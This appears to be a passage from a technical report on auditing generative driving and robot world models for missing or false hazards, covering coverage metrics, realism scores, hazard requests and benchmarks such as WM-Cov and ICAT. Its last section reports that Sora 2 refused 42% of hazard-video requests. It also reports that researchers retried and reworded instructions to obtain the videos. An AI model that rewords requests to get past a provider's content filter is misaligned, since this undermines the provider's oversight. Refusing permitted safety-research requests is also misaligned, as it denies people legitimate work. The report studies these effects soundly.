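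For the design domain, they attach tags to scenarios, such as "truck" or "changing lane left", and choose a target number n of examples for each tag in each scenario class. Let N(L, C) be the number of scenarios in class C with tag L. Then

coverage = Σ min(n, N(L, C)) ÷ (n × number of tags × number of classes),

where the sum runs over every tag and class. Suppose a generated sample contains five step-outs by day and none at night, along with 400 cut-ins by day and 90 at night. With a target of ten, coverage is (5 + 0 + 10 + 10) ÷ 40, or 62.5%. The cap at n prevents hundreds of cut-ins from making up for the missing pedestrians.

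The simplest measure for the data is the share of moments at which at least one scenario class applies. Other measures use the share of nearby road users that take part in a scenario, and some of these also account for how long they take part.

De Gelder and colleagues tested the measures on more than 40,000 km of driving filmed by drones over German motorways, using ten scenario classes and 18 tags. With a target of ten examples, design-domain coverage was 100%, but only about 75% of moments fell into any scenario class. In the rest, either no other vehicle was present or none was doing anything on the list. Adding one class, "no leading vehicle", would have raised the figure to 100%. This is a weakness, as the paper acknowledges, because a class as broad as "driving on motorway" covers every moment on a motorway without capturing what matters in it. False detections also raise the score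 and missed ones lower it, so an auditor should calculate coverage from corrected labels. Because the motorway data contained only cars and trucks, the list behind the 100% design-domain figure included no pedestrians.

In a generated world, moments that fit no class deserve some human review, because they will include both artifacts and unlisted hazards. The target n can also differ between classes. Braat, Buermann and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Did I Learn?* that complicated scenes take more practice to learn, and they reduce a scene's coverage score as its complexity rises.

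Pairwise coverage is the share of possible pairs of conditions that occur together at least once, such as low sun with a skip on the pavement. *ComOpT* (2021), a testing tool for driving systems, leaves out impossible pairs, such as a left turn on a straight road. The case for testing pairs comes from ordinary software. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) reports that tests of two- to four-way combinations find more than 90% of failures in such software. These tests can still miss a failure that needs five conditions at once. The same paper shows an image detector that found a pedestrian beside one type of white vehicle but missed the pedestrian when only the vehicle type changed.

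Rare pairs of conditions are often missing by chance. If two conditions each appear independently in 1% of clips, they appear together in an average of one clip in 10,000, and a sample of 20,000 has a 14% chance of missing the pair. The auditor can run the same calculation on an equal number of real clips to see how many gaps are normal. *WM-Cov* (2026) adds that generated events should count as evidence only after checks confirm that they match the request, are valid and aren't duplicates.

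### Why video scores miss a lost hazard

Developers usually report two scores for a generator: Fréchet Inception distance (FID) for images and, for video, Fréchet video distance (FVD), the realism score that NVIDIA used for OmniDreams. Both come from the same calculation. A network trained for some other task, such as recognising actions, turns each real and generated clip into a long list of numbers called features. The program then describes each set of clips by the mean of its features, μ, and their covariance, Σ, which records how the features spread and vary together. As Lee and Kim (2026), in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, set it out, with 1 for the real clips and 2 for the generated ones, the distance is

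‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁^½ Σ₂ Σ₁^½)^½).

Suppose the model omits a class that makes up a share δ of the real clips but reproduces everything else correctly. If the mean of that class lies a distance d from the mean of the other clips in feature space, the means of the real and generated clips differ by δd, and the first term is δ²d². For small δ, the second term normally shrinks with δ² as well. Omitting a hazard found in one clip out of 2,000 therefore adds about 1/40,000 as much to the first term as omitting an equally distinctive class found in one clip out of ten.

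Sampling noise easily hides such a small change. *Towards Accurate Generative Models of Video* (2018), which introduced FVD, showed that the score is usually above zero even when two samples come from identical distributions. In a time-series experiment, *Quantifying Quality of Class-Conditional Generative Models in Time-Series Domain* (2022) found that a Fréchet-type score changed little when a generator lost a few classes and rose sharply only when it lost many.

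The scores have other defects that matter for hazards. *On the Content Bias in Fréchet Video Distance* (2024) found that FVD rose only slightly when the researchers badly corrupted the motion in videos, though motion distinguishes a pedestrian stepping out from one waiting at the kerb. A few features can also dominate a score. When Lee and Kim compared images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a standard photo collection, one direction out of 2,048 accounted for 24% of the FID, and it mostly tracked whether a scene was simple or cluttered. In *MAD* (2026), a study of driving world models, the base video model got a better FVD than both versions tuned for driving, at each of two model sizes.

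*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* compared a model trained on accident videos with two baselines, which failed to generate most of the imminent collisions. In routine driving, the accident-trained model's FID and FVD scores were similar to or better than the baselines'. Someone comparing only these scores would have had little warning that the baselines missed so many collisions.

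### What precision and recall add

A single distance such as FID can't show whether a generator omits real content or adds false content. *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall* (2018) compared image sets with a reference set of five classes of photographs, and found that a set missing one class and a set with one extra got similar FIDs. Precision and recall measure the two errors separately. Precision is the share of generated clips that resemble real ones, and recall is the share of real clips that resemble generated ones.

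In a common version, the program draws a sphere around each generated clip in feature space, reaching to its k-th nearest generated neighbour. A real clip counts towards recall if it falls inside any of the spheres. *Orbis* (2025) applies precision and recall to the paths that cars take in real and generated video, to test whether a world model reproduces the range of real driving, including turns. This is useful for checking the car's own motion, but a car's path gives little information about the people nearby, such as someone standing behind a van.

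Recall responds to lost classes more strongly than FVD does, because it falls in proportion to δ rather than δ². Even so, losing a hazard that occurs in one of every 2,000 real clips can lower recall by at most 0.05 percentage points. A hazard that becomes rarer without disappearing is even harder to detect. *How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?* (2021) gradually replaced generated images of nine digits with images of a tenth, and standard precision and recall didn't change until the nine had vanished completely, because a few remaining examples were enough to keep the spheres in place. A world with a tenth of the step-outs it should have could therefore get the same recall as a correct one.

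In *Position*, Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025) ran simple tests on six pairs of such measures, and every measure failed many of them. None could reliably detect a large difference in one dimension when many other dimensions were identical. A street that differs only by one small figure at the kerb may be such a case. They conclude that no current measure can show whether a generator is good in absolute terms, though some can help to rank generators. The tests used artificial data, so the failures are easy to interpret, but the tests don't show how often these failures occur with real video.

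Recall is more useful when the auditor restricts it to one hazard. Given 200 real clips of people stepping out from behind parked vehicles, the auditor can find and watch the clips that have no generated neighbour. If most of these show children or take place at night, the auditor has found a pattern among the unmatched clips that an average would have hidden.

### Matching real frequencies or adding danger

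A count can also be too high, often because developers want it to be. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports that safety-critical interactions make up less than 0.03% of real driving time. In a world that matched this rate, an agent would get less than 18 minutes of dangerous situations in 1,000 hours of practice, so developers add more. *Cosmos 3* (2026), an NVIDIA report on world models, describes a synthetic driving dataset built around rare situations, including cut-ins and pedestrians on unusual paths. The dataset's makers can choose how often these situations appear.

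Making hazards more common also changes which behaviour earns the most reward. Suppose that an agent loses one point for slowing beside a van and 1,000 for hitting a pedestrian, and that a car which doesn't slow hits everyone who steps out. If pedestrians step out at the real rate of 1 in 2,000 vans, driving on loses half a point per van on average, so the agent learns not to slow. At 1 in 20, driving on loses 50 points, so the agent learns to accept any delay that loses less than that. Making the hazard a hundred times more common has the same effect as making the penalty a hundred times larger. A developer may well want a more cautious car, but it is better to choose the penalty openly than to change it by accident through the sampling rate.

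Weighting lets the developer give the policy extra practice with step-outs without distorting the average reward. The training program shows step-outs at 1 in 20 and multiplies their contribution to the average reward by the real rate divided by the training rate, here 0.01. This is importance sampling, which can also speed up the search for dangers. Test results need the same weighting. If a policy fails in 10% of step-outs and nowhere else, its failure rate is 0.5% in the enriched world but 0.005% at real frequencies.

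The recordings used to train the world model are a separate choice. The accident-trained model in *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* learned from an almost even mix of an accident dataset and routine driving, and crash clips in the accident dataset outnumbered uneventful ones by more than three to one. The model then generated false collisions in 8% of 50 uneventful clips from the accident dataset, against 2% for the baselines, and in no more than 1% of 100 clips from the routine dataset. The researchers fairly call these rates low, given how many real collisions the model anticipates. In a training world, however, even one false collision per hundred clips of a few seconds each would be far more than any real road has, and a test on 100 clips can't rule out a rate of a few per cent.

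A model can be trained on many hazards, provided that somebody counts how often the finished model generates them unprompted. The agent can also practise on many hazards, as long as the developer records how much each one was multiplied. The added cases need variety. If most of the extra pedestrians come from behind the same white van, the agent may learn to slow for white vans. In *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, each driving planner improved most on the scenes generated against it, which suggests that an enriched set made for one version of a policy may help the next version less. A separate test set with hazards at their real frequencies will show whether the added hazards have made the car brake for vans with nobody behind them.

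## Requesting specific hazards and checking what is delivered

If a count shows too few pedestrians stepping out from behind vans, the auditor's next step is to request one, since a model may generate on request what it rarely generates unprompted. But the pedestrian may not appear, or may appear in the wrong place or at the wrong moment, so someone has to check each clip against the request.

### Ways of asking

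Text is the easiest way to request a specific hazard. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* calls it the most flexible of Waymo's three controls. Text is also imprecise, because a prompt such as "a pedestrian steps out from behind the van" doesn't specify the distance, speed or timing.

Text can't call up an event that the model never learned. Seo, Veer and colleagues (2026), in *StressDream*, steered two versions of a driving model called Vista towards a collision described in words. One version had trained on collision videos and the other had not. The untrained version could not produce collisions even with steering, and it matched the description less well than random samples from the trained version. If many differently worded requests all fail, then, the model probably needs different training data. (By the rule of three, 60 independent failures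 put the success rate below 5%.)

Road layouts and boxes give more control over position. Waymo's layout control can also change the traffic lights and how other road users behave. *Ctrl-Crash* (2025) generates car crashes from a single starting frame, with boxes to guide the vehicles. Without the boxes, the direction of movement can be ambiguous. Flat boxes also don't capture rotation well, so a spinning car is hard to request. The model also struggles when the starting scene conflicts with the requested crash, as it might with a head-on collision on a street with no oncoming traffic.

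Another method is to edit the first frame, which sets who is present, while the agent and the model determine what happens next. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), researchers edited robot scenes to add safety-relevant elements, such as a person's hand near a red block. When the robot was told "Quick, grab the red block!", the generated video showed it moving its gripper to the block and touching the hand. The researchers then staged such scenes with real props and saw the same unsafe behaviour, which is much better evidence than the video alone.

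In *SafeGen*, Liu, Jing and colleagues (2026) fix the last frame as well. Their program takes an ordinary driving clip, paints a pedestrian into a later frame at the spot the car would reach soonest, and has a video model fill in the frames between. When they instead put the pedestrian in the first frame and either left the ending open or chose a harmless one, the clips often ended without a collision.

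Fixing the last frame produces the requested ending, but it makes the collision an input, so the clip is not evidence that the model can predict collisions. It also means an agent can't change the ending by braking. Many of the 850 clips show crashes that look unavoidable anyway. The time to collision was typically under half a second, and stopping would have required braking at 15 to 20 m/s², about twice what an ordinary car can manage on a dry road. Thirty licensed drivers rated the clips more realistic and more threatening than a rival method's, but a realistic clip can still show an unavoidable crash.

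A driver's ability to respond to a hazard depends on its timing, which *OnCue* (Ma, Song and colleagues, 2026) lets the tester specify. The tester sets when a hidden road user first becomes visible and when that road user would touch a reference car following the recorded route. The gap between the two moments is the reaction window. Both moments need to be checked, not just the gap, because if both come half a second late, the gap stays the same but the encounter happens in different traffic.

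Among the valid results, 90.1% to 96.6% met both times to within 0.2 seconds, depending on the type of road user. These percentages exclude requests that had already failed. Only 13.4% of vehicle requests had a suitable hidden starting place, and 5.2% of all vehicle requests produced an encounter on time. OnCue generates paths within recorded traffic, not video, so these figures don't show how well a video model would follow the same requests.

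Ma and colleagues count an encounter as valid even if the inserted vehicle touches some other replayed road user, and they record those contacts separately. In a comparison of vehicle encounters, such contacts occurred in 45.7% of OnCue's results. Another auditor might reject any clip in which the inserted vehicle drives through a bystander before the encounter being tested.

### Requested, realized and valid coverage

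*WM-Cov* is a bookkeeping method for interactive tests that works with any generator that can report what happened in a run. The tester first describes a scenario family: a map, a route, a starting state, the weather and light, a rule for how other road users respond, a prompt and a range of random seeds. The tester then divides the request into bins, such as "pedestrian steps out 10 to 20 metres ahead at night".

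Let Q be the set of requested bins, R the set of bins that occurred in the runs, and V the bins in R for which at least one acceptable run exists. With |Q| for the number of bins in Q, *WM-Cov* defines three shares:

requested-to-realized coverage = |R ∩ Q| ÷ |Q|

realized-to-valid coverage = |V| ÷ |R|

valid coverage = |V ∩ Q| ÷ |Q|

Suppose an auditor requests pedestrians at five distances, by day and by night, which makes ten bins. The runs fill eight of them, plus two that nobody requested, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a bus. After review, acceptable runs remain for five of the requested bins and one of the extras. The three shares are then 8/10, 6/10 and 5/10. (The first two don't multiply to give the third, because the unrequested bins enter only the second.)

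A bin counts as covered after a single acceptable run, even if the previous 199 requests failed. An auditor should therefore report the share of requests that succeeded alongside the coverage.

The method sorts runs with six labels. The examples here apply them to the pedestrian and the van.

| Label | Example | Does it count? |
|---|---|---|
| Valid failure | The pedestrian steps out 25 m ahead, and the car brakes late and hits them | Yes |
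| Valid safety-critical event | The car stops half a metre short | Yes |
| Valid safe case | The car has already slowed and stops comfortably | Yes, towards coverage |
| Duplicate failure | A nearly identical run ends in the same collision | Once, where variety matters |
| Conditioning failure | The auditor asked for night, and the clip shows noon | No |
| Artifact or invalid case | The pedestrian forms out of the van's bodywork | No |

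Whether an event is an artifact depends on its cause. *WM-Cov* contrasts a collision in which somebody plausibly fails to give way with an emergency stop caused by a break in the simulator's map. By that test, a hedge that flickers in the background doesn't disqualify a clip unless the car reacts to it.

Duplicates are harder to define. Two collisions with the same pedestrian at slightly different speeds could count as one finding or two, depending on what the log records about the road user, the lane and the time.

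The results go into an adequacy report for each combination of scenario family, generator, driving policy and test budget. The report gives requested-to-realized coverage, valid coverage, the number of valid failures (VF), the number of distinct failure modes, the total number of artifacts, invalid cases and conditioning failures (AI), and the average risk and realism scores. It also gives valid-evidence precision, VF ÷ (VF + AI). Precision leaves out runs that ended safely, so it falls when a developer improves the policy to fail less often, even if the generator hasn't changed.

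### When to stop

*WM-Cov* also has a rule for ending a series of runs. The tester looks at the most recent w runs and may stop when three things hold:

- valid coverage grew by less than a tolerance ε_c;
- the number of newly discovered valid failure modes was below ε_f;
- the uncertainty interval for the probability of failure is narrower than ε_p.

The artifact rate must also be below a threshold, and no required bin may be empty. The last condition is essential because a generator that keeps producing the same street soon stops adding coverage or new failures. Without that condition, it would seem to have finished.

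The tester chooses the tolerances, which can greatly change the number of runs needed. If a policy fails in about 5% of runs, an interval ten percentage points wide takes around 70 runs, and an interval one point wide takes around 7,300. Testing in the *WM-Cov* demonstration stopped after 66 runs, under a version of the rule that used coverage, failure modes and artifacts. With 66 runs, the interval for the failure probability can be as wide as 24 points. The runs must also be a random sample, because the estimate will be too high if the tester picked them for looking dangerous.

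### 360 requests in DriveArena

*WM-Cov* includes a trial on DriveArena, a closed-loop driving simulator with three parts. TrafficManager runs the background traffic and keeps the log, WorldDreamer generates the camera views, and a planner chooses the car's path. The researchers used two planners, UniAD and VAD, and two run lengths, 5 and 7.5 seconds. Their six prompts described default cloudy weather, a rainy dusk, night rain with blocked views, cyclists in fog at dawn, a lane closed for construction, and an aggressive cut-in near a crosswalk. They made 15 attempts for each combination of planner, run length and prompt, for a total of 360 requests.

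| Planner | Fully realized, 5 s | Fully realized, 7.5 s |
|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 84 of 90 | 58 of 90 |
| VAD | 90 of 90 | 72 of 90 |

In total, 304 requests were fully realized and 56 partially. A further 80 requests on different routes gave 74 full and six partial results.

DriveArena's 84% "fully realized" rate counts closed-loop runs that finished and left a complete log. The researchers did not separately evaluate whether the images matched the request, and they say the trial is not a test of visual realism. A run with the foggy prompt could count as fully realized even if the sky was clear and no cyclist appeared. The trial therefore does not measure requested-to-realized coverage as the formula defines it.

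The failures also look more like a software problem than a result of difficult scenes. Fifty of the 56 partial results came from the longer runs. The worst combination was UniAD's 7.5-second runs with the default cloudy prompt, where all 15 attempts ended without a response from the planner, although cloudy weather is presumably the easiest of the listed conditions to generate. And because TrafficManager moves the other vehicles, describing an aggressive cut-in only to the image generator would not make any car cut in.

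It is still worth reporting whether runs finish, because if runs with many road users stop early more often than runs on empty streets, the completed runs will make the world look emptier and safer than it is.

### Choosing 100 events out of 1,219

A generator can produce more dangerous events than people have time to review. Researchers studied this problem using 1,219 events from TeraSim, a system that generates risky traffic in the simulator SUMO. They labelled 230 as valid failures, 299 as valid safety-critical events and 690 as artifacts, then compared ways of choosing 100 events. The *WM-Cov* selector adds points for risk, realism and new valid coverage, and subtracts them for redundancy and artifact risk.

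| Selection method | Coverage | Valid failures | Artifacts or invalid cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.236 | 15 | 55 |
| Coverage only | 0.243 | 17 | 58 |
| Risk only | 0.092 | 100 | 0 |
| Realism only | 0.150 | 100 | 0 |
| *WM-Cov* | 0.229 | 99 | 0 |

Choosing for coverage alone gave a precision of 0.23 (17 ÷ 75). It gave no protection against artifacts, since a random hundred from this pool would contain about 57 of them on average. The *WM-Cov* selector found 99 valid failures and no artifacts. Its coverage was slightly lower than that of choosing for coverage alone, but about two and a half times that of choosing by risk.

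The selector gives a high artifact risk to events that already carry an artifact label. The absence of artifacts in the comparison therefore shows that good labels are useful once somebody has made them, but not that the method can recognise an artifact in a new clip.

These labels may also have been unusually easy to assign. The pool contains 989 episodes of hard braking and 230 collisions, and it also has exactly 230 valid failures. If every collision was labelled a valid failure, finding valid failures only meant picking the collisions. SUMO moves vehicles by rules, so it doesn't produce the false collisions that can appear in neural video when two cars melt together. The researchers also built a second pool to imitate a world model's mixed output, and choosing by risk alone picked 25 artifacts out of 100. But they decided what went into that pool, so it can't show how common artifacts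 are in a real generator's output.

The labels are another weak point. In a check of 141 events, labels agreed exactly for only 41%, and Cohen's kappa was 0.28 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Most of the disagreement was about duplicates, while the artifact labels matched perfectly, so the check supports the zero in the last row of the table more than the 99. Some of the 99 failures may be repeats, because one simulated run can log several events and none of the 1,219 events in the pool is labelled as a duplicate.

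### 300 inserted hazards

Checking that a requested hazard appears is easier when the hazard is an object with a known position. *Gen-NCAP* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents 300 interactive scenarios built from 47 clips in nuScenes, a public driving dataset. The scenarios are of eight kinds, modelled on the tests of Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates new cars for safety.

Each hazard begins as a sentence describing, for example, a white car coming towards the camera. An image generator draws the car, and another model turns the picture into a three-dimensional object. The language model GPT-4o gives the object a realistic size. GPT-4o then receives a camera image, a map of the scene from above and the requested hazard, and returns a series of positions for the object to follow. The software inserts the moving object into a reconstruction of the real street and renders the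 view from the test car. Finally, a video model repairs blur and edges that look pasted on before the planner receives the image and continues driving.

An auditor can read the object's path from the program, which is impossible with a text prompt to a pure video model. The repair step comes after the insertion, though, and could smooth away a small figure beside a van. Repair improved FID, an image-realism score, from 78 to 48, but that doesn't show whether the inserted objects survived. Somebody has to check for them in the repaired frames.

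All four planners crashed in most scenarios, with collision rates of 85.0% for DiffusionDrive, 85.3% for VAD, 86.3% for UniAD and 87.6% for SparseDrive. These differences are too small to rank the planners, since chance alone typically moves a rate from 300 scenarios by about two points. The order also changes with the measure, as VAD has the highest Gen-NCAP score at 39.4, while DiffusionDrive has 27.5. A scenario without a collision scores 100, and one with a collision scores 100 ÷ (1 + k·s·v), where k is a weight for the type of object, s is its volume and v is the car's speed. Hitting a child therefore scores better than hitting an adult at the same speed, unless k offsets the child's smaller volume.

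Li and colleagues also trained VAD on their generated data and tested it on *NeuroNCAP* (2024), an earlier benchmark with similar aims. The collision rate fell modestly, from 90% to 85%.

A collision rate of 85% could mean that the planners are poor or that the requested hazards were impossible to survive. Ma and colleagues separate the two by searching up to 1,316 manoeuvres for a safe one. They call an encounter reactive if a safe manoeuvre exists after the road user becomes visible, and anticipatory if they find one only when the car can see the road user earlier. In one set of 56 collisions that disappeared once the planner could see through obstacles, 35 still had a safe manoeuvre after the road user came into view, so blocked vision alone did not explain those 35. However, the search uses everyone else's future movements, so it may find escapes that no driver would.

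A low collision rate can mislead as well. *VaViM and VaVAM* (2025) reports a driving model that unintentionally avoided the road. It never met the hazards in the NeuroNCAP test, and scored above 4 out of 5 for safety. In 29 situations with a cyclist in OnCue, the planner LatentDriver avoided a collision when it had one second to react but crashed in the same situations when it had three. It was running about a second ahead of the reference car, so in the one-second test it had probably passed before the cyclist arrived.

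### Deciding whether a clip counts

The people or programs that judge a clip should not be the ones that helped to produce it. Seo and colleagues warn that steering can raise a score without any meaningful change in the video, so they evaluated their driving clips with separate judges. They also scored the event and its plausibility separately, and told one judge to ignore blur and flicker when deciding whether the event had happened. An auditor can apply the same separation in a short protocol:

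1. **Write the request down first.** Record the scenario class, the distance, the light and weather, and the reaction window, and save the prompt, boxes, starting frame, seed and model version.
2. **Check that the run finished.** Count an incomplete run as a failed request.
3. **Describe the clip without seeing the request.** Two reviewers write down what happens, who is involved and when they first become visible. If their description doesn't match the request, label the clip a conditioning failure.
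4. **Look for the cause of the danger.** Reject the clip if the event depends on something appearing from nowhere, changing shape or passing through a solid object.
5. **Check that the agent met the hazard.** If the car turned off or had already passed, the model delivered the hazard but the clip says nothing about how the agent handles it.
6. **Work out whether the agent could have avoided harm.** At 40 km/h, with a half-second delay and braking of 7 m/s², a car needs about 14 metres to stop. Keep unavoidable cases, but report them separately.
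7. **Mark duplicates by a rule fixed in advance.** For example, treat two clips as one finding if they share a starting scene, a type of road user and a path, and their reaction windows differ by less than half a second.

Suppose an auditor requests 100 night scenes with the pedestrian. Ninety-two runs finish, 60 show the right event, and 48 of those are free of disqualifying artifacts. The model's delivery rate is 48%, with a 95% interval from about 38% to 58%. The car meets the pedestrian in 40 of the 48 clips and could avoid a collision in 33. If those 33 include 12 duplicates, the auditor has 21 distinct tests of the policy from 100 requests.

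## Checking that danger ends as it would in reality

A clip can match a request in every detail except its ending. For example, a pedestrian might fade away just before an unavoidable collision. Because a false ending can look natural, an auditor needs cases where the real outcome is already known.

### Withholding a known ending

The test starts from a recording that ended badly. The auditor picks a moment shortly before the harm, gives the model the picture at that moment and the action that the driver or robot really took, and keeps back everything that followed. The model generates the rest. Reviewers who don't know which model made the clip then record whether the harm occurs. For driving, this gives

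collision recall = real collisions that the model also generates ÷ real collisions tested.

Supplying the real action is essential. If the model were free to set the car's speed, a clip without a crash might simply show a more careful driver. (Steering the model towards a crash, which is useful when searching for dangers, would spoil this test, because the tester would be supplying the ending.)

The auditor then repeats the procedure with recordings that ended safely:

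false-collision rate = safe cases in which the model generates a collision ÷ safe cases tested.

Neither number means much alone. A model that ended every clip in a crash would have 100% recall, and a model that never generated a crash would have a false-collision rate of 0%. A model that ignored the scene and generated crashes at random in 30% of clips would score 30% on both. The gap between the two numbers is zero for all three useless models, so it is the better measure.

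The right recall also depends on how long before impact the model starts. Half a second before, the crash is almost inevitable, so a good model should generate it nearly every time. Two seconds before, the other driver might still brake, so even a perfect model would generate the crash in only some of its futures.

### One hundred real crashes

*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* ran this test on 100 recordings from MM-AU, a public collection of accident videos. In every recording, the car carrying the camera was in the collision. Predictions began about 2.0, 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5 seconds before impact. From each start, each model generated one 25-frame clip, using one image and the camera car's recorded path but no information about how anyone else would move. The researchers labelled the clips by eye, with the model names hidden and the order shuffled.

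They compared two published driving world models, Vista and GEM, with their own model, which was trained on accidents. They trained it with extra weight on errors inside boxes drawn around other road users. Without that weight, the background would dominate the average error, because a pedestrian fills so little of the picture.

When started 0.5 seconds before impact, Vista generated the collision in 9% of 100 scenes (95% interval 5% to 16%), GEM in 12% (7% to 20%) and the new model in 86% (78% to 91%). Recall for Vista and GEM was low at all four start times, though it rose as the start moved closer to the crash.

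The safe cases were the 50 uneventful clips from the same collection, so a model could not succeed by predicting a crash whenever it saw dashcam footage.

| Model | Collisions in real crash scenes | Collisions in uneventful clips | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model, trained partly on accidents | 86% | 8% | 78 points |
| GEM | 12% | 2% | 10 points |
| Vista | 9% | 2% | 7 points |
| A model that always crashes | 100% | 100% | 0 |
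| A model that never crashes | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The new model's gap is impressive, but the safe clips were easy. They come from the earliest part of each accident video, before anything abnormal began, so they match the crash scenes in camera and picture quality but not in danger. A model that generated a crash whenever another vehicle was close ahead could do well on both sets of clips, so the result doesn't establish that the new model can tell a crash from a near miss. The 8% rate is also based on only four of 50 clips, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 19%.

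A more awkward problem is that the supplied path may itself reveal the crash. The clips appear to run at about six frames a second, and the new model receives the car's position at frames 5, 10, 15 and 20. When prediction starts half a second before impact, all four positions fall after the impact, and a car that has just crashed tends to stop short or swerve. Every model received the same recorded path, but only the new one had trained on accidents and could have learned to link such a path with a crash. How much this contributed to the 86% is unknown. An auditor can prevent this by supplying the path the car would have taken without the impact, continuing at its last speed and in its last direction.

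The new model also had the advantage of training on other videos from the same collection, so its recall on crashes from another source might be lower. Vista and GEM missed about nine collisions in ten. One still image doesn't show them how fast the other car is moving, but that is a weak explanation for so many misses, because the vehicles are usually very close half a second before a crash.

### Four ways to avoid a crash

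The researchers sorted the crash-free clips from the 0.5-second start by how the collision had failed to happen:

- **The camera car left its path.** It slowed or stopped before the conflict, although the supplied path said otherwise. This was the most common escape for both Vista and GEM.
- **The gap stopped closing.** The other vehicle kept pace with the camera car, or the whole scene froze or degraded.
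- **The other road user changed speed or direction.**
- **The other road user vanished.**

The first two accounted for nearly two-thirds of the 100 scenes with each of the older models. In one recording, a van crosses in front of the camera car and the two collide. Vista made the van fade away, while GEM stopped the camera car. In another, the camera car rear-ends the car ahead. Vista made the car ahead move along with the camera car, and GEM made it accelerate away.

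If the generated car slows when the policy's command was to hold speed, the policy gets credit for braking it didn't do. A program can detect this error fairly easily, without human reviewers, by estimating the camera's motion in the generated clip and comparing it with the supplied path.

Prescribing everyone's movements makes a collision more likely to appear but doesn't guarantee one. In 158 scenes, the researchers drew boxes to guide vehicles or pedestrians onto new paths. In their model's output, vehicles moved sideways in the picture about 96% as far as prescribed, and pedestrians about 84%. A pedestrian who doesn't move far enough may stop just short of the car, so the clip shows a near miss instead of the collision the tester arranged.

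### When the ending decides the action

The researchers also tested how false endings affect the choice between candidate paths. They chose 200 scenes from NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded drives that scores a planned path from 0 to 1. In each scene, two driving policies proposed very different paths, one scoring above 0.9 and the other below 0.2. The world model generated a future for each path, and a program picked the path whose future showed safer, smoother driving and better progress.

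The chosen paths averaged 0.637 with Vista and 0.783 with the new model. Always choosing the better path would have given 0.959. These averages imply that Vista led to the better choice in roughly 58% to 66% of scenes and the new model in 77% to 82%, while choosing at random would be right in 50%. The new model therefore removed a little under half of Vista's wrong choices, on scenes picked because the choice mattered.

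The other six trials used a real vehicle. A safety driver drove an electric research van along a closed route in Wisconsin while somebody pulled a pedestrian dummy across its path on a wheeled cart. In three trials, the dummy came from behind a parked vehicle. The researchers took ten frames from each trial, five before the dummy began to cross and five while the driver was braking for it. For each frame, the world model generated one future in which the van continued and another in which it braked, and the driver's real choice counted as correct.

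| World model | Correct before the crossing | Correct during the crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Vista | 30 of 30 | 9 of 30 |
| New model | 27 of 30 | 30 of 30 |

A program that always continued would match Vista's perfect first column. In one frame during a crossing, continuing scored 0.75 and braking 0.59 with Vista's futures, compared with 0.06 and 0.98 with the new model's. Because the conflict is missing from Vista's futures, the scoring program applies no penalty for getting too close. It also treats the road as clear, so it marks the braking car down for making little progress.

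These sixty frames come from six short drives with one van, one route and one dummy, at roughly 7 to 14 km/h, so they are much weaker evidence than sixty independent decisions would be. All three of the new model's mistakes were early braking in the last frame before the dummy moved, and the researchers reasonably call those errors cautious. The trials have one advantage over the 100 crashes, because neither supplied path came from a car that had crashed and the model therefore had to detect the danger from the picture.

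### Frozen shrimp in hot oil

There is no large library of filmed accidents for testing robots in kitchens, laboratories and factories, so *ICAT* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses written records. Its 909 cases are built from 88 documents, of which 27 are incident reports and 61 are standards or safety guidance. The guidance supplied 308 of the 350 hazards behind the cases, so most of the expected endings are based on safety authorities' warnings rather than actual incidents.

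One hazard, taken from an experiment by the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, is tipping frosted, battered shrimp into an uncovered pot of oil at 175 °C. The frost turns to steam almost at once and throws the oil out of the pot, which can burn people or start a fire.

For each case, the video system received a picture of the scene before the accident and an instruction that described the robot's actions without mentioning the consequences. An image generator made the pictures, and human checkers rejected more than a third of them. Three reviewers then scored each video on three links in the chain:

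- **Scene:** 1 if the dangerous conditions survive, such as the shrimp still being frozen, otherwise 0.
- **Trigger:** 1 if the robot completes the risky action, otherwise 0.
- **Outcome:** 0 for a harmless or contradictory ending, 0.4 for partial signs of harm, 0.7 for the right kind of harm at the wrong severity, and 1 for the right kind and severity.

If the scene or trigger failed, the outcome scored zero, so flames in a kitchen where nobody dropped anything earned no credit. A chain counted as complete only if the scene and trigger both succeeded and the outcome averaged at least 0.8.

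Each of the six systems produced eight videos per case, and the best of the eight counted. Google's Veo 3.1 completed the full chain in 121 of 909 cases, or 13.3%. OpenAI's Sora 2 completed it in 67, or 7.4%. SkyReels-V2, HunyuanVideo, Wan2.5 and the robot world model WoW never completed it.

Some of those failures don't concern endings, because the robot never dropped the shrimp. Veo preserved the scene and carried out the trigger in 515 cases, and 23.5% of these ended as documented. Another 30% showed no sign of the documented harm, and the rest showed a partial or weaker version. Sora did both in 387 cases, of which 17.3% ended as documented. These rates are generous because they come from the best of eight attempts. Across all eight videos, the rates were 14.7% for Veo and 9.8% for Sora.

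Nobody knows how often frozen shrimp makes a pot of oil erupt, so 100% is not the right target, and it is hard to say how far 23.5% is below the true rate. The four systems at zero more clearly understate the danger. They preserved the scene and carried out the trigger in a combined 1,084 cases but never produced the documented harm, and no plausible set of real accident rates would give that result.

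### Refusals, other endings and short clips

Sora 2 refused 5,266 of 12,538 requests (42%). Lai and colleagues retried until they had eight videos for every case, rewording the instructions in 214 cases. Their main scores exclude refusals. When they used only the first eight requests in their original wording and counted refusals as failures, Sora's score fell from 17.3% to 16.0%, so retrying and rewording had raised it only slightly. Refusals are a bigger worry for a training world. A program that retries until it gets a video will fill the world with whatever the provider's filter lets through, and developers may not notice what is absent unless they log every refusal as a missing hazard.

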